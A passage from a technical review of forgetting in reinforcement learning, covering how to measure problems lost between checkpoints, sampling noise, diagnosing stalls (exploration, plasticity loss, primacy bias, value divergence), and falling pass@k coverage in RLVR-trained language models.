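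Sanati and colleagues propose a measure that avoids this problem but takes more computation. A copy of the learner trains for k steps on outcomes sampled from its own predictions. Those outcomes contain nothing new to the learner, so if its predictions shift on average, the training procedure has lost information. They call the size of this shift the propensity to forget. In an agent learning to balance a pole on a cart, the propensity to forget rose and then fell along with the error in the agent's value estimates. The measure needs no task boundaries, but its absolute size can't be compared across domains, and because it is a single number, it doesn't identify which behaviour is at risk.

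### Problems lost and gained between checkpoints

Forgetting is easier to define for a language model trained with automatic grading, because every answer is either right or wrong. An experimenter can save checkpoints during the run, test each one on the same problems and compare the results.

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RLoop*, measured forgetting within a reinforcement learning run of a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, sampling 32 answers to each problem at each checkpoint. For each pair of checkpoints, their learning matrix gives the share of problems that only the later one can solve, and their forgetting matrix gives the share that only the earlier one can solve. Forgetting was often above 10% and reached 35%, with the highest values between distant checkpoints. Early in the run, the model learned to solve more problems than it forgot. Later, forgetting caught up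 with learning and accuracy stopped rising, although the model was still learning to solve new problems.

Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, use a stricter criterion that needs no extra sampling. GRPO already samples a group of answers to each training prompt, eight in their main experiments. They count a prompt as mastered if all eight are right, and define

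retention = prompts mastered at both checkpoints ÷ prompts mastered at the earlier one.

An ordinary run may not return to a mastered prompt for a long time, so this run included scheduled reviews. Of 1,275 reviews of previously mastered prompts, 269 (21%) contained both right and wrong answers. A prompt that failed a review went back into the queue for another, so the same prompt could be counted more than once. The reviews were also the proposed remedy for forgetting, so the 21% figure is not an estimate for ordinary training.

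Percentages like these depend on what the experimenter divides by. Suppose a model solves 100 of 200 problems at one checkpoint and 110 at a later one:

| | Solved later | Not solved later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved earlier | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| Not solved earlier | 35 | 65 | 100 |
| Total | 110 | 90 | 200 |

Accuracy rises from 50% to 55%, while retention is 75%. The 25 lost problems are 12.5% of all the problems but 25% of those the model could solve before. An advantage of dividing by all the problems is that the share learned minus the share forgotten (17.5% minus 12.5%) equals the 5-point rise in accuracy. However, like the measure of Harmon and colleagues, this rate can never exceed the earlier accuracy, whereas dividing by the problems solved earlier gives a rate that can reach 100%.

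Qin and colleagues measure forgetting as a share of the prompts mastered earlier. Zeng and colleagues define the learning matrix as a percentage of all validation problems and present the forgetting matrix as its converse, so their 35% is probably also a percentage of all validation problems. But their introduction puts the loss late in training at about 30% of "the knowledge acquired during early training", which sounds like a share of the problems solved earlier. The two readings imply different amounts of forgetting. Their validation set was a mathematics competition with 30 problems, and the checkpoint they chose for final testing solved 63% of them at least once in 32 attempts. For a checkpoint like that, losing 35% of all the problems would mean losing more than half of those it could solve.

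*Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) reports that a model given 320 samples per problem solved 91 of 150 problems at step 50 of its training. At step 275, it solved only 58 of those problems and no new ones. The 33 lost problems are 22% of the total and 36% of those solved at step 50. The model also lost particular ways of solving problems, as only 31% of the distinct correct solutions found at step 50 turned up again at step 275.

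Counting problems as solved or unsolved misses partial losses, such as a fall in the success rate from 90% to 40%. Shen and colleagues instead track the success rate m(q, t) of each prompt q at each checkpoint t. With m*(q, t) for the best rate reached so far, they define

attained gain = average of m*(q, t) − m(q, 0);

unrecovered loss = average of m*(q, t) − m(q, t).

The attained gain minus the unrecovered loss equals the overall change in accuracy. For example, if the success rate on a single prompt rises from 20% to 80%, falls to 30% and then climbs back to 70%, the attained gain is 60 points, the unrecovered loss is 10 and the overall change is 50. The model regained the other 40 points of the fall, so they do not count as unrecovered.

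The table gives their results for ordinary GRPO training, without any remedy for forgetting. Pass@1 is the average success rate, and pass@64 is the chance that at least one of 64 attempts is correct.

| Test problems and model | Pass@1, before → after (%) | Attained gain (points) | Unrecovered loss (points) | Pass@64, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles, Qwen2.5-3B | 6.5 → 93.4 | 92.6 | 5.7 | 76.4 → 98.0 |
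| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-3B | 15.5 → 23.1 | 17.2 | 9.6 | 63.6 → 54.0 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 23.7 → 34.4 | 28.2 | 17.5 | 77.3 → 68.8 |
| Programming, Llama3.2-3B | 23.8 → 60.5 | 45.8 | 9.1 | 80.8 → 69.8 |
| Number puzzles, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.4 → 31.8 | 31.5 | 0.2 | 22.4 → 31.8 |

In mathematics, the 8-billion-parameter model gained 10.7 points overall, but it would have gained 28.2 if it had kept its best success rate on every problem. No single checkpoint was that good, because success rates on different problems peaked at different times. On the number puzzles, the model forgot very little, mainly because it stopped learning early and so had little to forget. Low forgetting scores in continual learning can be misleading for the same reason.

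The results also depend on which problems are used. The table uses held-out test problems. When Shen and colleagues measured the programming models on their training problems instead, the unrecovered loss stayed small. In mathematics, it grew during training even on the training problems.

### What a fall in pass@k shows

Researchers often infer forgetting from a fall in pass@k at large k, because many papers report pass@k and few track individual problems. For a single problem with success rate p,

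pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

At large k, pass@k is very sensitive to problems that the model rarely solves. If p falls from 2% to zero, pass@1 falls by only two points, but pass@64 falls from 73% to zero. Unrecovered loss is based on pass@1, so it would barely change. It is therefore useful to report a measure of coverage alongside it.

The inference is indirect, partly because a benchmark score averages over problems. Suppose a model's success rates on two problems change from 50% and 2% to 90% and zero. Average pass@1 rises from 26% to 45%, while average pass@64 falls from about 86% to 50%. The fall shows that the model has lost something, but not which problem or when. Most papers also compare the end of training with the base model. A fall then shows that the model has lost an ability from pretraining, whereas episodic forgetting is the loss of something learned earlier in the same run. Detecting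 episodic forgetting requires scores from checkpoints in between.

A rise in pass@k does not rule out forgetting either. Zeng and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@32 on three of four benchmarks, for example from 76% to 70% on a standard set of math problems. Pass@32 rose from 47% to 63% on the fourth, the competition they used for validation, but they also found forgetting of up to 35% between checkpoints on that benchmark.

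### Sampling noise

A model that samples its answers can fail a problem it just solved, even if the model hasn't changed. If its success rate on a prompt is 95%, it has a 0.95⁸, or 66%, chance of answering correctly eight times out of eight. If a recheck requires all eight answers to be correct, about a third of rechecks would therefore look like regression. Requiring 16 correct answers out of 16 makes this worse, because the same model would then pass only 44% of the time.

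The 21% of reviews with errors in Qin and colleagues' run is well within this range. A model that forgot nothing would produce the same figure if its success rate were 97.1% on every prompt. Prompts also enter the mastered set partly by luck, since a model can get eight right answers out of eight on a prompt it does not reliably solve. If success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, 47% of the prompts that passed once would fail an immediate second test of the same model.

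Qin and colleagues also count validation problems that the model has solved at some point but currently gets wrong. Under ordinary GRPO, this count climbed steadily while accuracy levelled off. However, the count can rise by chance even if the model's success rates stay the same. For example, if each check uses one sampled answer and the success rate on a problem stays at 10%, the problem has a 31% chance of being counted at the fifth check and a 78% chance at the twentieth, because the model has had more opportunities to solve it once.

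Their comparisons between training methods are more informative, since noise affects both methods. They took prompts that had passed a review by step 200 and later sampled 16 answers to each from two models, one trained with reviews and one without. The model trained with reviews gave at least one wrong answer on 11.5% of the prompts, and the other model did so on 15.3%. This comparison still favours the model trained with reviews, because its own results determined which prompts were included, and the other model may never have mastered some of them.

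In another test, Qin and colleagues started two branches from the same checkpoint and reviewed the same mastered prompts immediately in one branch and after a delay in the other. The gap in retention between the branches grew as the delay increased from 5 to 40 steps, a pattern that noise alone would not produce. But reviewing a prompt also trains the model on it, so the gap could come partly from improvement in the branch that reviewed the prompts immediately rather than decay in the other.

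Noise can also look like forgetting in a forgetting matrix. If a problem has the same chance s of counting as solved at two checkpoints, it will look forgotten with probability s(1 − s), which is at most 25%. If one correct answer in 32 samples counts as solving a problem, a problem with a constant 2% success rate per sample is close to this maximum. A forgetting rate of 10% of all problems could arise by chance if two fifths of the problems were this borderline. A rate of 35% is harder to explain this way, although Zeng and colleagues' validation set has only 30 problems, so each one changes the rate by more than three percentage points. Their best evidence for real forgetting is that the rate was higher between checkpoints that were further apart, since noise in an unchanged model would not depend on distance.

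*ReSI-Math* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) happens to show how noisy these scores can be. The researchers trained models on one problem at a time and scored the checkpoints with 16 answers per problem. One checkpoint appears twice in the results, at the end of one stage and the start of the next, and on one problem it scored 5 out of 16 the first time and 10 out of 16 the second. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in about one pair of scores in nine. A drop that persists over many checks is stronger evidence of forgetting. Another model in the paper scored 16 out of 16 on a problem before training moved to a different one, and its next 14 scores on the old problem were all between 8 and 12.

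*Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* has the most direct control for noise. It took 33 problems the model had apparently lost and 33 matched problems it had kept, and sampled up to 2,048 new answers to each from the late checkpoint. The model solved every kept problem within 64 samples but none of the lost problems within 2,048. The losses were therefore real, at least for any practical number of samples. If the success rate had not changed, a problem the model had solved only once in 320 attempts at step 50 would have had just a 0.2% chance of going unsolved in all 2,048.

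The best of several noisy scores tends to be too high, which affects both attained gain and unrecovered loss. To correct for this, Shen and colleagues split the 160 answers per prompt at each checkpoint into two halves. They use one half to pick the best checkpoint and the other to estimate its success rate, then swap the halves and average the results. This method can understate forgetting but does not systematically overstate it. To judge a change on an individual prompt, they calculate how large a difference could arise by chance if the success rate had stayed the same. With 160 answers at each checkpoint and a success rate near 50%, chance could explain changes of up to about 11 points.

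A sound protocol can combine these controls by fixing the problems and sampling settings in advance and drawing two separate batches of answers at the earlier checkpoint. The first batch is used to select the problems that count as mastered, and the second is used to measure how many of these pass again when the model has not changed. If 70% of these problems pass in the second batch and 60% pass at a later checkpoint, the loss is 10 percentage points, rather than the 40 that a single batch would suggest. Publishing the number of problems kept, lost, gained and never solved lets readers choose their own denominator.

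The number of samples needed depends on the question. Detecting a fall from 95% to 85% on one prompt, with an 80% chance of detection and a 5% false-alarm rate, takes about 140 answers at each checkpoint. An average over several hundred prompts needs far fewer answers per prompt. Measuring how much forgetting varies between runs requires training the model several times, because repeated sampling from one run can't show that variation.

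The same design works for a game-playing agent if the simulator can restart from saved states. The experimenter saves states from early in the run, plays many episodes from each with the early and late policies, and compares the returns. Repeating the early policy's episodes shows how much of the difference is due to chance.

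## Finding the cause when performance stalls or falls

Forgetting is only one reason why an agent's score may stop rising or start to fall, and different causes should show different signs. If the agent needs more training, it should keep improving as the run continues. If it explores too little to find better behaviour, few of its recorded attempts should be much better than its average. If its network is too small, a larger one should do better, and no network of the original size should be able to represent the better solution. If the network has lost some of its ability to learn (its plasticity), a new network should learn more from the same data. If the cause is forgetting, the agent should get further when the new learning takes place in separate weights, where it can't damage old behaviour.

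*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes lasting forgetting from the "stability gap", a sharp drop in performance on old tasks that occurs during a switch to new ones and later recovers. Because some drops are temporary, it is worth testing again after further training before looking for a cause.

### Comparing the best attempts with the average

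A quick way to check exploration is to compare an agent's best attempts with its average one, as Berseth (2025) does in *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?* The best attempts are the top 5% by return, either from the whole run or from recent experience. If they are hardly better than the average, the agent has found little worth learning from, and exploration is probably the limit. If they are much better, the agent has found good behaviour but has not learned to repeat it.

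Across several games and two standard algorithms, the agent's best attempts earned two to three times the return of its learned policy. In Montezuma's Revenge, the policy's return stayed near zero although the agent had produced many high-scoring attempts. In many of the games, the gap did not shrink with more training, so too little training is probably not the cause. Adding a reward for exploration raised the returns but also widened the gap.

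Luck alone can produce a gap of this size. If a policy's returns follow a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 50, its top 5% of attempts will average about 203. Berseth therefore also used games with no randomness, where replaying the recorded actions reproduces the score exactly, and still found a gap. Some of it came from the agent's random exploratory actions. In a simplified version of Breakout, the agent came close to its top 5% when it always took the action it rated best, so the comparison should include a test with exploratory actions switched off.

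A large gap does not show why the agent fails to learn from its good attempts. Forgetting and lost plasticity could both produce one.

### Restarting from the plateau

Fedus and colleagues designed the Memento experiment to test for forgetting within a single game. They first used Montezuma's Revenge, with an agent based on Rainbow, an improved successor to the standard game-playing agent DQN, and an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. The agent's score quickly reached 6,600 and then stopped rising. They then made a copy of the agent that started every episode from the point where the original had got stuck. The copy had its own weights and trained only on what happened after that point, so nothing it learned could damage the original's play in the earlier rooms. It reliably got past the plateau and reached a maximum score of 14,500.

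Training the original for longer did not lift it above 6,600, and neither did doubling its network's capacity. Poor exploration also seemed an unlikely cause, because the original's replay buffer (the store of past experience it trains on) contained experience from beyond the plateau. The copy made progress whether it started with the original's weights or with random ones. This is evidence against lost plasticity, because if training could no longer improve the original's weights, a copy that started with them should have stalled too.

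To repeat the experiment across the Atari games, Fedus and colleagues needed an automatic rule for choosing the starting point. They took a recorded attempt by the trained agent and chose the moment it first reached its highest score.

| Change | Median gain over the original agent |
|---|---|
| Rainbow, copy started from the plateau | 25% |
| DQN, copy started from the plateau | 17% |
| Rainbow, trained for twice as long | 3.3% |
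| Rainbow, twice the network capacity | 7.4% |

Each type of agent improved in about three quarters of the games. The Rainbow copy took 5 million frames to match the median gain the original made in an extra 200 million. The figure for doubled capacity is uncertain, because an appendix to the paper reports no median gain from it, but both values are far below 25%.

### How one part of a game affects another

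The Memento experiment shows that separate weights help, but it does not measure interference directly. Fedus and colleagues did so with their measurements of prediction error by score segment, which they arranged in a matrix for each of four games. Each entry is the relative change in error on the column's segment after training on the row's segment. They held the target values fixed during each measurement, so any change in error came from changes in the network's weights.

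Pong's matrix shows falls almost everywhere, while the matrix for Montezuma's Revenge shows them only on the diagonal, where the training and test segments are the same. Q*bert mostly resembled Pong. Breakout was closer to Montezuma's Revenge, and training on its later segments damaged predictions for earlier ones more than the reverse. That direction is more harmful for an agent that moves through a game and trains mostly on the segments it reached recently.

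The copies had made progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Breakout but not much in Pong or Q*bert, so the results of the two tests match in all four games. However, four games is a small sample, and Pong is a weak comparison. A game of Pong ends at 21 points, and a strong agent already wins nearly every point, so a copy has almost no room to improve. A larger prediction error also does not necessarily change which action the agent prefers.

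### What else the restart changes

Besides having separate weights, the copy starts every episode at the plateau, so it practices and explores only beyond that point, while the original has to play through the earlier game each time. Doubling the original's training does not give it the same amount of practice there. Its replay buffer contains some experience from beyond the plateau, but that may not be enough. The 25% gain therefore reflects both the separate weights and the better starting point.

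A fairer control would train one shared network on episodes from both starting points. If it learned the later part of the game but forgot the earlier part, interference would be the likely cause. If it learned both, the original network had mainly lacked practice beyond the plateau.

The rule for choosing the starting point is also rough. An agent can reach its highest score just before an unavoidable death, and Fedus and colleagues attribute most of the copies' failures to bad starting points. When they started copies from several high-scoring states instead, the copies improved in more games, but the median gain fell to 11.9%, which they attribute to the difficulty of learning from more varied states. A copy that fails to improve is therefore only weak evidence against forgetting.

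The choice of initial weights made little difference across the games. Rainbow copies did somewhat better when they started with the original agent's weights, while DQN copies did somewhat better with random weights. Loss of plasticity may have limited some of the DQN agents, but it does not explain the general pattern.

*MEMENTO*, an earlier workshop talk on the same work, describes the best evidence against a shortage of capacity as the cause. The researchers trained an agent with separate value functions for different parts of Montezuma's Revenge, which improved learning. They then trained a single network of the original size to reproduce what the separate value functions had learned. It succeeded, so the original network was large enough to represent the better solution but had failed to learn it.

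### Loss of plasticity

Forgetting damages what a network has learned, while loss of plasticity reduces its ability to learn new things. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues demonstrated the difference in supervised learning, where exploration plays no part. They trained a network on thousands of tasks in sequence, each requiring it to distinguish two kinds of image, such as cats and houses. The tasks did not get harder, and each test covered only the task the network had just trained on, so forgetting old tasks could not lower the score. Accuracy reached as much as 88% on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task it had fallen to about the level of a linear model, which has no hidden layers.

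In another experiment, Dohare and colleagues added image classes five at a time and kept all the old data available. They compared the continuously trained network with one trained from scratch on the same classes. At first the continuously trained network did better, presumably because its earlier training helped. After 40 classes it began to fall behind, and with all 100 classes its accuracy was 5% lower.

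This comparison is harder to make in reinforcement learning, because a new agent would behave differently and collect different data. Nikishin, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection*, found a way to refresh the network without immediately changing its behaviour. They freeze the network's last layers, add newly initialised layers and subtract a frozen copy of those new layers:

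prediction = old layers (frozen) + new layers (trained) − copy of the new layers (frozen).

The new layers and their copy start out identical, so their outputs cancel and the change doesn't immediately affect the agent's predictions. The number of trainable weights also stays the same. If the agent then improves faster than an untouched version, extra plasticity is the most likely reason.

In the Atari game Phoenix, the original agent had stopped improving, and injection doubled its final score. In Assault, the agent had also stopped improving, but injection made no difference. Nikishin and colleagues found that, at around 2,800 points, Assault starts to require an action that had not mattered before, which suggests that the agent stalled because it failed to explore. In Robotank, a healthy case, the agent was still improving steadily and gained nothing from injection.

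If the injection doesn't improve performance, the network may still have lost plasticity, because the injection replaced only the last two of its five layers. Each setting also had only three runs. The injection helped larger networks less, which complicates the usual test for a lack of capacity, because a larger network may do better simply by keeping its plasticity for longer.

An agent can lose plasticity even when its task never changes. Dohare and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the robot failed in every episode. Most units in its network had become dormant, meaning they were almost never active. Judged by its behaviour, the robot also showed episodic forgetting. Lost plasticity can explain why it never relearned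 to walk, but something else must have disrupted the walking in the first place, so finding one failure does not rule out the other.

It is also possible to measure plasticity directly during a run. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, add a random offset between −1 and 1 to each of the network's current predictions, train the network briefly to fit the results, and calculate

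plasticity = (error before − error after) ÷ error before.

If the error falls from 0.5 to 0.1, plasticity is 0.8. The targets start from the network's own predictions, so the initial error is about the same throughout the run and early and late measurements are comparable.

They used this measure on three simulated walking and running tasks with varying amounts of noise in the agent's observations. On a four-legged running task, most runs that did no better than random behaviour had lost nearly all their plasticity. On a humanoid walking task, agents often failed after only a mild loss. On the easiest task, noise made the networks more plastic on average, and higher plasticity was correlated with slightly worse final performance. Low plasticity is therefore a reason to investigate, but a plastic network can fail for other reasons.

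Exploration can affect plasticity. In *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) studied PPO agents that choose actions by adding random variation to a preferred action, and found that the amount of variation significantly affected how much plasticity the network lost. An experimenter who sees performance improve after increasing exploration therefore can't assume the cause was the agent finding better behaviour, because the network may also have lost less plasticity.

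### The primacy bias

The primacy bias is almost the opposite of forgetting, because the agent holds on too strongly to what it learned first. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a tendency to overfit early experience in a way that harms later learning. They showed an extreme case with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that learns both a policy and value estimates. The agent collected 100 data points, trained on them 100,000 times and then continued normally. It had still not recovered after nearly a million steps of new experience.

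In a more realistic version, the agent made nine training updates for every step in the environment. It also performed badly, so the researchers gave its replay buffer to a new agent with random weights. The new agent learned quickly, so the failed agent had collected good enough data but could not learn from them. If poor exploration had caused the failure, the new agent would have struggled with the same data.

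A new network can also do better if the old one has lost plasticity, so this test does not distinguish lost plasticity from the primacy bias. Timing and the number of updates per step give some evidence of which is the cause. The primacy bias arises early and gets worse when the agent trains more often on each piece of data, whereas Dohare and colleagues saw plasticity decline over many tasks. However, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), an earlier version of their paper, suggests that the primacy bias could itself result from lost plasticity. Bordne and Biedenkapp also found the largest losses of plasticity very early in training.

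Another explanation is value divergence, in which an agent's value estimates grow far beyond any return it could obtain. This can happen because the agent uses its own estimates as part of the target for new ones, so errors can compound. *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios* (Hussing, Voelcker and Gilitschenski, 2024) found that a simple form of normalisation let agents learn with many updates per step without resetting any weights. The paper argues that overfitting may therefore not fully explain the primacy bias.

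Diverging value estimates are easy to detect. If no reward is larger than 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99, no return can exceed 100, so estimates in the thousands must be wrong. Bordne and Biedenkapp tracked the largest value estimate in each training batch. The standard agent's estimates diverged on the four-legged running task with high noise, but not on the humanoid task. Bordne and Biedenkapp conclude that in the hardest noisy settings, unstable value learning mattered more than a gradual loss of plasticity.

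### Why a reset can erase knowledge

To remedy the primacy bias, Nikishin and colleagues proposed reinitialising some or all of the network's layers at regular intervals while keeping the replay buffer. On a set of simulated control tasks, this raised the typical score of soft actor-critic from 501 to 656. Performance dropped after each reset, but the agent usually recovered quickly by training on the stored experience.

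The reset erases what the reinitialised layers had learned, and the agent recovers only because it can relearn this from the buffer. When the researchers also emptied the buffer periodically, performance suffered badly. How much to reset also depends on the agent. Resetting the whole network worked well for soft actor-critic, whose inputs were simple measurements such as joint positions. For an Atari agent that learned from images, resetting only the last of five layers worked best, probably because the earlier layers held useful visual features that were slow to relearn. A language model trained with GRPO usually has no such buffer of its pretraining data, so a large reset could destroy abilities that further reinforcement learning would not restore.

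Several methods try to restore plasticity with less damage. Dohare and colleagues reinitialise only the units that contribute least to the network's output. In one experiment, this replaced about one unit in a layer of 512 every 200 updates. The simulated robot whose performance had collapsed under ordinary PPO kept improving with this method and a mild penalty on large weights. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) proposes changing how much each training sample counts instead of reinitialising units.

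*FIRE* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) treats the reset as an optimisation problem. For each weight matrix W, the method looks for the closest matrix V that satisfies VᵀV = I, which means that the layer stretches all directions equally. For example, a layer that multiplied one input by 3 and another by 0.2 would now multiply both by 1. Staying close to W is meant to preserve knowledge, and the even scaling is meant to restore plasticity. In tests on images, text and reinforcement learning, the method outperformed both ordinary training and standard resets. Han and colleagues assumed that the old data remained available, so these tests do not show how much knowledge would survive without it.

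A reset is also a poor diagnostic test because it can help in several ways. It can remove early overfitting, restore plasticity or clear diverged value estimates, and the sudden change in behaviour also adds exploration. Plasticity injection is a clearer test because it initially leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged.

### From symptom to likely cause

Each test in the table should compare branches that start from the same checkpoint, and each branch should be run several times because a single run can improve or collapse by chance. More than one row may apply to the same agent.

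| Symptom | Test | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks get worse just after a switch | Continue training and test them again | Stability gap, if they recover without the old data |
| The score is still rising slowly | Continue the run unchanged | Too little training, if the rise continues |
| The best attempts are hardly better than the average | Add an exploration bonus, or start some episodes beyond the obstacle | Poor exploration, if the agent then improves |
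| The agent plays early situations worse than it used to | Compare old and new checkpoints from the same saved states | Forgetting, if the loss exceeds the variation between repeated tests |
| The score is flat although the agent has reached later stages | From the plateau, train one copy with separate weights and one shared network that also practises the earlier stages | Interference, if the separate copy progresses and the shared network loses its earlier skill |
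| The agent learns less and less from new data | Inject plasticity, or train a new network on the same data | Lost plasticity, if the refreshed or new network learns more |
| The agent fails early, with many updates per step | Give its replay buffer to a new agent, and try fewer updates | Primacy bias, if both help and value estimates are normal |
| Value estimates exceed any possible return | Add normalisation and track the largest estimate | Value divergence, if the estimates settle and learning resumes |
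| New networks of the same size also stall | Train one to imitate a better solution, then try a larger one | Too small a network, if only the larger one succeeds |

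## Why keeping old solutions and searching for better ones can conflict

A policy's probabilities for the answers to one prompt add up to 1, so raising the probability of a new answer lowers the total probability of the others. Many training methods for language models limit this shift with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, a frozen earlier copy of the model. The penalty protects old behaviour, but it also makes it harder to raise the probability of good answers that the earlier copy rarely gave.

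### The conflict in the objective

Let π be the current policy, π₀ the reference policy, r(y) the reward for answer y, and β the weight of the penalty. Training tries to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π‖π₀), where KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π₀(y)].

The KL divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. To find the best policy, define

π*(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

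where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r(y) and substituting the result into the objective gives

β ln Z − β × KL(π‖π*).

The first term does not depend on π, and the second is zero only when π equals π*. The optimal policy is therefore π*, which multiplies each answer's reference probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

In an invented example with three possible answers, the reference policy usually gives A, which is half right, and almost never gives C, which is fully right.

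| | Reward | Reference policy | Optimum, β = 0.5 | Optimum, β = 0.1 | Optimum, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 89.9% | 95.8% | 85.8% | 3.9% |
| B | 0 | 10% | 3.9% | 0.06% | 0.00002% |
| C | 1 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 14% | 96% |
| Average reward | | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.98 |

With β = 0.5, even perfect training gives the best answer, C, a probability of only 0.3%. A starts out 899 times as likely as C, and C's higher reward makes up for this only when β is below about 0.074. Near that value, a small change in β determines whether the policy mostly keeps the old answer, A, or mostly replaces it with C.

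Replacing A with C is an improvement if the reward measures everything that matters, but it is harmful if the model needs A's method for other prompts, since the reward on this prompt does not measure how useful the method is elsewhere.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check scores the model's own answers, usually with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The optimum then multiplies the probability of every right answer by the same factor before rescaling. If the reference policy solves a prompt with probability p, the optimal policy solves it with probability

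p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p),

which is never lower than p. For any positive β, then, a policy that could set its probabilities for each prompt separately would lose no coverage at the optimum. When coverage does fall under such rewards, the cause must lie in how training approaches the optimum, through the limited number of samples or the weights that prompts share. Without a penalty, any policy that gives only right answers is optimal, so the objective does not favour keeping more than one of them.

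### The limit set by sampling

The formula for the optimum uses the reward of every answer, but a model in training gets rewards only for the answers it samples. In the example, 64 samples from the reference policy have only a 6% chance of including C. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 3,000 samples.

Training on the other answers can make C even rarer. Suppose the policy gives each answer a score s and makes its probability proportional to eˢ. If a group of samples contains only A and B, a GRPO step without a penalty raises A's score, lowers B's by the same amount and leaves C's unchanged. If those two scores each change by 1, C's probability falls from 0.1% to 0.04%, because A now has a larger share of the probability. The chance of finding C in the next 64 samples falls from 6.2% to 2.5%.

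### Falling coverage in language models

Experiments with language models show a similar pattern. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them when both were allowed tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a benchmark of quantitative problems, the original 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

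To follow the change over time, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 competition problems. They used GRPO with eight answers per prompt and no penalty for diverging from a reference model. They tested the trained model on those problems and on 821 others.

| Training step (scores in %) | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
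|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Test accuracy (pass@1) rose mostly in the first 150 steps, while coverage (pass@256) fell mostly after that. From step 150 to step 450, pass@1 on the test problems rose by another 3.2 points and pass@256 fell by 4.4, so someone tracking only pass@1 would have had no reason to stop training.

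Yue and colleagues also list which problems each model could solve. On a 30-problem mathematics competition, a trained model solved 19 problems, all of them among the 23 that its base model solved. In a sample of programming problems, the model could no longer solve four problems after training and could solve one new one. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the base models' coverage. The researchers read the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest solvable problems in a school mathematics set, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of the base model's 25 problems.

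Less varied output partly explains this. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's answers more random, slightly improved the trained model's coverage. But even when its output was as varied as the base model's, it solved fewer problems at large k.

### Interference between problems

Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, attribute the loss to interference between problems. When a model takes a small step of size η on answer y to problem x, the log-probability of answer y′ to another problem x′ changes by approximately

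η × A(x, y) × [∇ ln π(y|x) · ∇ ln π(y′|x′)].

A(x, y) is the advantage, which is positive if the answer scored better than the group's average. The term in brackets is the dot product of two gradients, and it plays the same role as the overlap between inputs in the two-weight model. If the dot product is negative, reinforcing a right answer to one problem makes the right answer to the other less likely.

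To observe this, they sampled answers to the training problems from the base model and tracked the probability of the right ones during GRPO training. This probability fell steadily, and after about 300 steps pass@256 on four mathematics benchmarks fell below the base model's. Across pairs of checkpoints, larger falls in this probability were correlated with larger falls in pass@128. The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because checkpoints further apart tend to differ more on both measures.

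Problems that the model already solves often produce more right answers to reinforce, so they contribute more to the updates. The paper calls this effect "winner-take-all" and gives an example of the harm it can do. The Qwen2.5-Math models can solve problems either by writing code or by reasoning in ordinary language. Ordinary language was more accurate on the training problems, and the models gradually stopped using code during training. Code had been more accurate on Minerva, so coverage there fell. The reward depended only on the training problems, so training did not preserve a method that was better only on other problems.

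The usual reference penalty does little to prevent this. KL(π‖π₀) weights each answer by its current probability, so a rare answer barely affects it. In the three-answer example, a policy that matches the reference except that it never produces C has a KL(π‖π₀) of just 0.001. The reverse divergence, KL(π₀‖π), weights answers by their reference probability and would be infinite. The difference is much smaller if C only falls to a hundredth of its reference probability, where KL(π‖π₀) is about 0.001 and KL(π₀‖π) is about 0.004. Yue and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same and gave much lower pass@128 than training without it.

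Nguyen, La and colleagues propose SELF, which trains only on problems where the model's greedy answer (built from the most likely word at each step) is wrong, and penalises KL(π₀‖π) instead. On Minerva, ordinary GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's pass@1 from 11.6% to 29.4% but lowered its pass@256 from 66.9% to 60.7%. SELF raised both, to 30.4% and 71.7%. Across three models and four benchmarks, SELF ended with higher coverage than the base model in nine of twelve cases, and GRPO did so in two. SELF's pass@1 was at most about two points lower than GRPO's. Much of the loss in ordinary training was therefore avoidable. However, SELF changes both the training problems and the penalty, and these comparisons do not separate the two effects.

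### Longer training and reference resets

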